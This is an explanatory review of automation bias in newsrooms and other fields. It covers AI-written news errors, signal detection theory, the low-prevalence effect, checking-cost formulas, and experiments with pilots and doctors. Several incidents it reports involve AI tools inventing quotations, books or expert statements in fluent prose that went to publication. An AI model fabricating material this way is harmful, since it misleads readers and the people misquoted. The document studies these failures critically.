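# Automation bias and machine-written text: do readers and editors assume it is free of errors?

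## Automation bias and machine-written text: the background

In April 2026 *The Sacramento Bee*, a California newspaper, published an article that an AI tool had reworked from an earlier story by the paper's reporters. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused a politician of harming them. The reporters had reviewed the new version and missed the mistake, according to *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The newspaper's owner, McClatchy, maintains that the sentence was at most unclear about which witness had made a statement.

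Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, even when evidence against it is at hand. Someone who follows a navigation app down a road marked closed is showing automation bias. Psychologists know it mainly from aviation and medicine. Whether it also affects people who read and edit machine-written text matters because keeping a "human in the loop" has become the standard answer to AI's mistakes, as Trattner observes in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (2026). If reviewers assume that the text is right, their review protects readers less than it appears to.

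### The basic terms

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ..." (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). Their definition includes two kinds of resulting error. A commission error is acting on or approving an automated output that is wrong, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's wrong "correction" of a surname. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer overlooks a misspelling that has no red line under it. Participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of unsafe prescriptions, made both kinds of error, missing dangerous prescriptions when no alert came and acting on false alerts.

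With machine-written text, most failures of this kind would be commission errors, since the editor approves the faulty sentence. Omission errors can occur when software also does some of the checking. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, one AI model suggests headlines and search terms, and a second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. A journalist who approved a bad headline because the second model had not flagged it would be making an omission error.

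Automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means monitoring a system less than its real error rate warrants. For example, a traveller might stop checking the departure board because the airline's app has always shown the right gate. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds two conditions, a system that has generally been reliable and the end of a shift. An editor clearing a queue late in the evening could easily face all three conditions.

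An editor who knows that a machine wrote a text may trust it more or less for that reason, depending on the editor's general view of machines. The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut that machines are accurate and impartial. A shopper who adds up a handwritten bill but never a printed receipt is using it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to trust an output less because a machine produced it, as when a diner loses interest in a restaurant on learning that an algorithm picked it. Research on journalism shows some signs of both. *Automated Content Production*, a book chapter on automated news, mentions a "halo of authority" around stories that software writes from data. Siitonen, Laajalahti and Venäläinen (2023), in *Mapping Automation in Journalism Studies 2010–2019*, cite an experiment by van der Kaa and Krahmer in which journalists considered a journalist much more trustworthy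 than a computer.

### Believing, not checking, and checking in vain

Definitions of automation bias differ on whether it is a belief or a behaviour. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes it as a tendency to over-trust automated suggestions, which is a belief. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept the system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, which is a behaviour. The difference is important because, although the two often go together, a person can believe a text and check it anyway, or distrust it and send it out unread to meet a deadline.

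Sometimes the person who published an AI error says they assumed the text was accurate. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive who blogs about journalism, published quotations that AI tools had made up. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases, records his explanation that he had worked from AI summaries, "trusting they were accurate". Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the technology site Ars Technica, also published quotations that his source had never said. He explained that he had been working while unwell, had ended up with paraphrases in his notes, and had failed to compare them with the original blog post. His account clearly describes a missed check, but it is much weaker evidence that he assumed the AI's text was accurate.

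Editors can also check a text and still miss errors. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) reports that his book *The Future of Truth* went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, yet came out with 26 quotations that did not hold up. Editors and proofreaders had challenged citations and caught the dead links and false reference numbers, but some errors that "read cleanly" survived. Rosenbaum has a reputation to defend, but the pattern is plausible, and it could occur even if nobody believed the text was free of errors.

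A few measures keep these things apart. A reviewer is any person who must check a machine-written text before someone uses or publishes it. Error prevalence is the share of texts, or of claims in them, that are wrong before review. The detection rate is the share of existing errors that the reviewer catches, and the rest is the miss rate. If every faulty text is either repaired or published as it stands, then

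share of published texts with an error = error prevalence × miss rate.

If a tool puts an error into 2 of every 100 summaries and the reviewer catches half of them, 1 published summary in 100 is wrong. A tool that puts errors into 10 of every 100 gives the same result if its reviewer catches nine in ten. A count of published errors is therefore a poor measure of how carefully reviewers checked. To measure the detection rate, researchers plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in a text and see whether reviewers find them. Silent edits, which change a published text without a correction notice, make the public count even less reliable. At the Bee, for example, someone removed the disputed sentence and the paper ran no correction.

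### Two ways for a machine to write

Template-written news comes from software that inserts data into sentences people wrote beforehand. *Automated Content Production* compares the simplest version to Mad Libs, the game of filling gaps in a ready-made story. Klackspark, a Swedish site that covers local football, uses this kind of software to publish match reports of about a hundred words. The software starts from structured data, meaning facts already sorted into fields such as the teams, score, scorers and league table. Rules determine which facts to include and in what order. Other rules determine the wording, so that a one-goal win might get "edged past" and a five-goal win "thrashed", and a last step handles verb agreement and plurals. People have to supply all the knowledge involved, even the fact that runs, not hits, decide a baseball game.

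Such a system rarely makes a typing or arithmetic mistake. It fails when the data are bad or its rules don't cover what happened. CJR's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) gives an example of each. In May 2015, sensors in California picked up signals from earthquakes in Japan and Alaska, and the US Geological Survey mistakenly reported three sizeable earthquakes in California. Quakebot, the *Los Angeles Times* program that drafts earthquake stories from the agency's alerts, produced a story for each, and the paper published them. According to the guide, the editor "trusted the algorithm" and did not verify the information, which would make this a commission error in the strict sense. Two months later, an automated Associated Press earnings story wrongly reported that Netflix's share price had collapsed, because the rules did not account for a stock split.

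Errors of this sort also spread across many stories. At RADAR, a British local news project, four writers can produce fifteen templates a week, and each template can generate 250 local versions. One faulty rule could spoil all 250. But the fault lies in a specific row of data or line of code, and a single repair fixes every later story.

A language model works quite differently. It is a program whose developers have trained it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given some words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the prediction again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

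P(w₁, w₂, w₃, …) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

Developers train the model further to follow instructions, and a newsroom tool will usually give it a source document, which makes its output much more likely to be true. But the procedure has no separate step for checking each sentence against a record of facts unless somebody adds one. When the needed material is missing, the most probable output can still be a well-formed sentence. In May 2026, for example, a journalist at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier article. The article never made it into the tool's input, and the tool returned invented material.

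Model-written news means stories, summaries or quotations produced wholly or partly by a language model. It fails by inventing things in fluent prose. How often this happens depends heavily on the task. When Trattner asked people in Norwegian newsrooms, one called it "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content in general. Another said it "almost never" happened in short versions of stories that the newspaper's own reporters had just finished.

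*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, attributes the ease with which people overlook text that language models invent to automation bias. A simpler possible explanation, which deserves equal weight, is that an invented quotation in good prose looks exactly like a real one, whoever or whatever wrote it. The summarising systems that *Automated Content Production* examined in the 2010s did not write this well. One produced a motor-racing report with nonsensical verbs and sentence fragments, which no editor would have let through. Now that systems write better, reviewers can no longer rely on bad prose as a warning sign.

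### From weather forecasts to 2026

Automated news began about half a century before ChatGPT. An early program used some eighty prewritten phrases to turn the output of weather models into written forecasts, and financial news services later built alerts in much the same way. The *Los Angeles Times* began generating homicide reports from coroner's data in 2010 and was running Quakebot in 2011. The Associated Press automated its company earnings stories in 2014. *The Washington Post* published about 500 automated articles during the 2016 US elections, and by mid-2017 eleven of fourteen news agencies in one survey were using or developing automation. Nearly all of this automation relied on templates, partly because publishers feared that statistical methods would produce garbled text.

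The change came at the turn of 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and similar systems entered the debate. The technology site CNET had already started publishing financial explainers drafted by an in-house AI engine in November 2022, and Norwegian newsrooms began publishing AI-written summaries in 2023. By late 2026, VG was using a model to generate headlines and other details for roughly 200 new articles a day. A second model checked the output. In October, it rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across the newsrooms that use the system, and journalists reviewed the rest.

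McClatchy went further and used AI on the text itself. Its "content scaling agent", the tool behind the Bee's article, runs on Anthropic's model Claude, according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. The tool takes a reporter's story and produces versions for other audiences. In CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee’s use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026), a union officer explained that a report on a school district might come back with a headline and angle for parents. The company told its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", which could well encourage them to check its output less carefully. Some sites at the bottom of the market seem to do little checking of any kind. In November 2026, Tameez's *A group of AI-generated local news websites* (2026) drew attention to a London site whose story about a school conversion in Enfield was apparently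 lifted from a Connecticut newspaper's report on the American town of Enfield.

### Four routes to publication

An error in machine-written text can reach readers because nobody planned a review, a reviewer missed it, someone broke a review rule, or the editor didn't know a machine had written the text. Automation bias explains some of these much better than others.

A reviewer's automation bias cannot explain errors in text that nobody planned to review. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a summer reading list with books that do not exist, in a supplement that had gone into the paper "without review from our editorial team". The newspaper had misplaced its trust in a supplier, King Features, whose freelancer had not disclosed the use of AI. In other cases, managers can drop a review because they trust a machine.

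Missed errors are a natural place to look for automation bias. CNET's editors outlined 77 stories, then expanded and edited the AI drafts, and the site later issued corrections on 41 of them. The editors knew that AI had produced the drafts, but editors miss errors in human copy too. The corrections alone can't establish automation bias because they don't show whether the same editors would have caught more errors if a colleague had written the drafts.

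In May 2025, the Danish newspaper *Politiken* published a fact box full of mistakes. Someone had used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own, and nobody verified the result, although the guidelines required it. That person may have trusted the tool, or there may have been no time to check. An outsider cannot tell without testimony like Vandermeersch's.

Trust in machines cannot explain an editor's lapse if the editor did not know that a machine wrote the text. *Science* magazine removed an article in September 2026 after finding that its author had impersonated a real freelance journalist and had apparently used AI to write it. Its managing news editor said that the team had "trusted this 'person' and shouldn't have". The *Mississippi Free Press* ran an AI-written column under a false identity in April 2026, and its opinion editor became suspicious only when an invoice arrived in a different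 name. Both editors misjudged someone they believed was a human writer. Automation bias could still affect a contributor who knows that the text came from a machine, before it reaches an editor. Tobitt reports, for instance, that a freelance critic for *The New York Times* admitted in March 2026 that an AI tool had put another reviewer's language into his draft and that he had failed to notice it.

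## Why reviewers miss rare errors: the theory

Reviewers can miss errors in machine-written text for reasons that have little to do with their opinion of machines. Psychologists found several of these reasons by studying people who monitor control panels or search X-ray images. Their work suggests that errors get harder to catch as the machine improves, because they become rarer and reviewers have less reason to expect them. But a better machine also makes fewer errors, so working out whether readers end up better or worse off requires a calculation.

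### Watching a machine that is usually right

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. Much of that remaining work is monitoring, or watching the system and stepping in when it goes wrong.

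Drawing on experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop monitoring a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge objected that people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". An editor who has to tick a box marked "reviewed" could likewise tick it without noticing what the text says.

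Her other argument is that operators may not know enough to check the computer's work. A company installs a computer because it does a job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more information than a person can, and faster, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". She added that skills fade without use, so an operator who has only monitored for years may be out of practice when the system fails.

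Editing is in some ways easier than monitoring an automated process. An article doesn't change while the editor reads it, and there is usually a source to compare it with, so an editor can check one article properly. Checking 200 a day, nearly all of them fine, is closer to the monitoring Bainbridge described. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but when a language model invents a plausible quotation, the error is hard to notice.

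Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, linked complacency to competing tasks and also explained automation bias mainly through attention. If the system is reliable, nothing bad happens when a person looks away, so the person learns that looking less is safe and looks even less. The review found this pattern in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

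Checking does not always prevent errors, either. Some participants in the reviewed experiments called up information that contradicted an automated recommendation and followed the recommendation anyway. They may have discounted the information or looked at it without taking it in. Similarly, an editor can have the source open and still approve a misquotation.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer may miss many errors because they can't tell wrong texts from correct ones, or because they can but are reluctant to flag anything. Signal detection theory is a mathematical method for separating these two possibilities. In this theory, every text strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Wrong texts usually seem more suspicious than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer needs a cut-off and flags every text above it.

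Two rates describe the result. The hit rate, H, is another name for the detection rate. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct texts that the reviewer flags by mistake. The function z turns each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling wrong texts from correct ones. A higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before flagging a text.

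In a made-up example, two reviewers, Anna and Ben, check the same texts. Anna flags 80% of the wrong texts and 10% of the correct ones. Her d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and her c is about 0.22. Ben flags 50% of the wrong texts and only 2% of the correct ones, so his d′ is about 2.05 and his c is about 1.03. They are almost equally good at telling wrong texts from correct ones, but Ben misses half of the wrong texts because he is more reluctant to flag a text.

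Anna catches more errors than Ben, but she isn't necessarily the better reviewer. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 texts are wrong. Anna catches 16 of them but also flags 98 correct texts, which someone then has to check. Ben catches 10 and flags about 20 correct texts. Whether Anna's six extra catches justify 78 extra false alarms depends on how much harm an error does.

The theory gives a best value for c, on the usual assumption that both groups of texts follow bell curves of equal width. If p is the share of texts that are wrong,

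best c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.1 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, the best cut-off (c) is 0 when half the texts are wrong. When only 2% are wrong, the best c rises to about 1.85, and the reviewer catches just 21% of the errors. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best c at 2% falls to about 0.76, and the reviewer catches about 62%. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that flagging less when errors are rare can be sensible. It becomes a failing when the reviewer's cut-off is too high for the harm that a missed error would do.

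### The low-prevalence effect

Experiments show that people flag less readily when the thing they are looking for is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the best-known demonstration, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, volunteers searched images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

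Two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the result and questioned what it meant. Their 20 volunteers looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. The half who worked under ordinary conditions missed 10% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. Their false alarms fell from 0.70% of the tool-free displays to 0.06%. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 3.7 at both the 50% and 2% rates, while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. This rough calculation suggests that the volunteers could recognise a tool equally well at both rates but were much less ready to report one when tools were rare.

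The other half of the volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Their final miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%, and rarity had no statistically significant effect. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. The volunteers took less than three seconds per display on average, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explained many missed tumours.

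Later evidence from radiologists counts against that reassurance. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade report on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reports that participants missed 30% of the cancers in a clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and only 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common. Because the cases were the same, the cancers missed in the clinic can't have been harder to see, although a clinic and a test session differ in other ways. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists further evidence of the effect in airport screeners and drivers, and describes the effect as hard to reduce.

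*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of this work, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and supports the distinction between sensitivity and criterion. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity changed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

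Researchers still disagree about the cause. Either a habit of answering "absent" or a considered judgement that targets are unlikely would raise the criterion. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. If mind wandering is the main cause, the low-prevalence effect resembles the lapses in attention of Bainbridge's bored operator.

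One kind of error can also be rare within a larger set. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players in a game about spotting 78 illegal items found only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, against 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. Even so, an editor used to catching wrong dates could easily overlook a kind of error that turns up once a year.

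### Does the effect extend to text?

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the older vigilance experiments used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a medical image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A text also stays in view, so the mammography results are a better guide to editing than the half-hour limit.

Researchers have tested the effect on emails, with conflicting results. Sawyer and Hancock put malicious attachments in 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. People had more trouble spotting the threat the rarer it was, according to a summary by the security company Kaspersky, but the sample was only 33 students. Wei's master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (2023), used real emails and more of them. Participants saw phishing messages at rates of 1%, 3%, 5% or 20%, and their miss rates,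 sensitivity and criterion did not differ significantly. A null result in one thesis can't rule out the effect, but the evidence for text is much weaker than the evidence for images.

Editors also get little feedback. After they approve an article, they usually hear nothing unless a reader complains. This could matter a great deal, because Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in studies that told people after every image whether they had been right. This is probably because hearing "correct, nothing there" hundreds of times teaches people to expect nothing. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to count more borderline cases as belonging to it. An editor without feedback might likewise start flagging harmless wording as real errors became rarer.

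Emails and X-rays are also easier to judge than much machine-written text because the evidence is often in front of the reviewer. If a reviewer who only reads the text is as likely to flag a genuine quotation as an invented one, H equals F, d′ is zero, and no cut-off can separate the two. The reviewer has to open the source to tell them apart, so the most important decision is whether to check it.

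### When a check is worth making

Checking takes time, and nobody can check everything. A simple rule is to check a claim when the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

p × d × L > k

Here p is the chance of an error as the reviewer sees it, d is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss that catching it would avert, and k is the cost of checking. Dividing both sides by d × L shows how likely an error must be before a check pays:

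p > k / (d × L)

Suppose that a check costs $2 of an editor's time, catches 80% of errors and averts a loss of $100 for each error it catches. The check is worthwhile if the claim's chance of being wrong is above 2 / (0.8 × 100), or 2.5%. The editor should therefore check a claim with a 4% chance of being wrong and can reasonably let through one with a 1% chance.

This makes it possible to distinguish bias from reasonable trust. An editor who skips the check because good records show the tool is wrong 1% of the time is trusting it about as much as it deserves. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, objected to early research on complacency on these grounds, arguing that someone who seldom checks a system that seldom fails may be checking often enough. But if the real rate is 6% and the editor assumes 1% despite a string of recent corrections, the editor is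 misjudging the tool, and this can fairly be called automation bias.

An editor might also know that the rate is 6% and skip the check anyway, perhaps because of a deadline. If a check half an hour before publication costs the equivalent of $10, the threshold rises to 12.5%. A poor checking method also raises the threshold. If rereading the text without its source catches only 20% of errors, the threshold at the original cost is 10%, and the editor may fairly conclude that rereading is a waste of time. Opening the source would be better, if it doesn't cost too much more.

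Under this rule, an editor will check too little when other people bear most of the loss. Suppose the same error costs the editor only $10 in embarrassment, and the other $90 falls on the person misquoted and on readers. An editor who considers only the $10 will check a claim only if its chance of error is above 2 / (0.8 × 10), or 25%. Claims with a chance of error between 2.5% and 25% then go unchecked, although checking them would be worthwhile for everyone taken together. This can happen even when the editor has an accurate view of the tool, so training people to distrust AI would do little about it. Making the publisher pay for errors might help, if the publisher then gave its editors more time.

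### How many errors get through

The share of published texts with an error is the error prevalence times the miss rate, so for N texts with at most one error in each,

published errors = N × p × (1 − d)

Here p is the real share of texts with an error. The detection rate d now covers all texts, including those that nobody checked. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in the texts they check, but checks only three texts in eight, has an overall detection rate of 30%.

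The figures below are illustrations for 1,000 texts.

| Error prevalence | Detection rate | Errors before review | Errors published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 100 | 30 |
| 5% | 30% | 50 | 35 |
| 2% | 30% | 20 | 14 |

In the second row the tool makes half as many errors as in the first, yet readers see more of them, because the reviewer has become so much less attentive. In the third row the reviewer is just as inattentive, but the tool is good enough to make up for it. In general, replacing an old tool with a better one makes the total worse when

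new p × (1 − new d) > old p × (1 − old d)

Readers see more errors only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If reviewers used to miss 30% of errors and the tool's error rate halves from 10% to 5%, they would have to miss more than 60% before readers were worse off. At the old rates, 3% of texts were published with errors, so any tool with an error rate below 3% does better even with no review.

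The low-prevalence effect alone seems too weak to reverse the benefit of a better tool, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare but far fewer targets overall. At the miss rates in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people viewing 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets at 50% prevalence and 3 of 10 at 1%. In the ordinary condition of Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, they would miss 19 targets per 1,000 displays at 10% prevalence and about 6 at 2%.

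A better tool would probably make things worse only if reviewers did something more drastic, such as skipping most checks. This could realistically happen, since recruiters in one experiment put in less effort when they had a better AI. The errors that remain may also be harder to find. If a tool stops making spelling mistakes but still occasionally invents a quotation, p falls, and d falls too even if the reviewer works as hard as before. A fall in the detection rate is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless the errors are equally hard to find. Planting the same errors in both tools' texts would make the comparison fairer, although Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a system's failures would make the operator lose trust in it.

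Publishing more texts can also cancel the gain. With the tool in the table's third row, the newsroom publishes 14 errors in 1,000 texts. If the tool is so cheap that the newsroom uses it for 2,500 texts, and the reviewer performs the same, the total rises to 35, which is more than with the worse tool and the careful reviewer. The rate per article is still less than half as high, so an individual reader is better off, but more people may be misquoted. The formula also counts a wrong kick-off time and a false accusation as one error each. To decide where to spend its reviewers' time, a newsroom would need to weight each error by the loss it causes, as the checking rule does.

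## Experiments on over-trust in aviation, medicine and other work

Researchers first studied automation bias in simulated cockpits. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people notice fewer problems when a computer helps them keep watch than when they watch alone. Their best-known experiment, published in 1999, included a group with no computer aid, a comparison that many later experiments lack.

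### Students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, her report to NASA on this research. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

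Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The other half had only the map and the gauges. The experimenters told the first group that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

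Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Both groups faced identical events, so the gap of 38 percentage points is strong evidence that having the aid made people less watchful. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, even though the map or gauges contradicted them. Almost a quarter followed all six. The other group had no aid to follow, so it has no equivalent figure. But the correct information was on the same screen, so it is hard to explain this many errors without the aid's influence.

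The students did not think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Only three of the 40 called it completely reliable, and even they estimated, when asked for figures, that it sometimes failed. The students in this classic demonstration of automation bias therefore underrated the aid and still failed to check it. Those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but this may be because students who checked more noticed more of its mistakes. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors.

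Students who used the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because the aid helped them with the 88 events on which it worked properly. Reporting only the 12 events on which it failed would have made the aid look harmful.

Skitka also tried to find out whether people follow a computer's wrong instructions because they never look at the other evidence, or because they look at it and trust the computer more. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and generally chose the more reliable one. On average, they did not favour the computer. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't look at the other evidence. If she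 is right, an editor who sees the source next to a machine-written sentence should catch more errors than one who has to look for it. But some participants in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed did look at the other evidence and still followed the wrong advice, so putting the source on the screen may not be enough.

### Professional pilots and controllers

Students in psychology experiments have little experience and nothing at stake, so in *Automation Bias* Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all the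 pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs of fire.

This part of the research had no group of pilots without the false message, but other studies do have a comparison. In one that Aviation Today mentions, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed problems automatically. Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes over-trust even among experienced air-traffic controllers, in a 2005 simulation where they had a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed, considerably fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they had been working without it.

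### Counting the right errors

To show automation bias, an experiment needs to compare people who receive wrong machine advice with people who receive either no advice or the same advice from a human. Without such a comparison, a high rate of following bad advice can be misleading, because people also make mistakes on hard cases without help and take bad advice from other people.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation Bias: A Systematic Review*, pooled medical experiments that compared clinicians with and without decision-support software. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had it were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those without it (uncertainty range 11% to 44%). This is a relative increase, so its practical size depends on how often clinicians are wrong without the software.

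Suppose that 100 doctors see a difficult case without help and 30 of them get it wrong. If wrong advice from the software increased errors by 26%, about 38 would get it wrong. Thirty of those errors would have happened anyway, so the advice caused about eight. Now suppose that another 100 doctors hear the same wrong advice from a colleague, and 37 get the case wrong. Seven of the eight extra errors would then come from hearing bad advice at all, and only one from hearing it from a machine.

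This last distinction affects what might prevent the eight extra errors. Teaching doctors to be suspicious of machines could remove at most one of them, unless it also made doctors more careful about advice in general. A newsroom may not care about the distinction, because the errors do the same damage whatever their cause.

### Doctors and AI advice

The largest effects in medicine come from an experiment that had no group working unaided. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

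| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Because the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

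Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that the AI system was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the answers, and that real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Sánchez therefore treats the results as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, not as an estimate of how often it misleads them in practice. The unrealistic error rate could bias the result in either direction. For example, it gave the radiologists more chances to notice that the system was unreliable, so they might be even less alert in a clinic, where errors are rarer.

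In a smaller study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. According to Sánchez, when the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. The missed cancers are comparable to Skitka's unannounced events, and detection fell by a similar amount. The exact numbers are uncertain because the sample was very small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

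*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a larger study with similar results, in which 223 healthcare professionals made simulated diagnoses. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline, although correct advice made them far more likely to be right.

Language models add a new difficulty because they give reasons in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors could see the original recommendations, and the other half could see a version in which the researchers had deliberately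 put errors into three of the six.

Doctors with the original recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the averages include some who did not.

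The trial shows that faulty advice leads to worse results than good advice, even among trained doctors. It can't show that faulty advice is worse than none, because every doctor had access to ChatGPT. It also can't show that the training was useless. Sánchez observes that testing the training would require a group of untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

Doctors can also trust a language model too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have done much better if they had accepted its answers. The researchers suggested that some doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the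 model poor questions, but they did not test these explanations.

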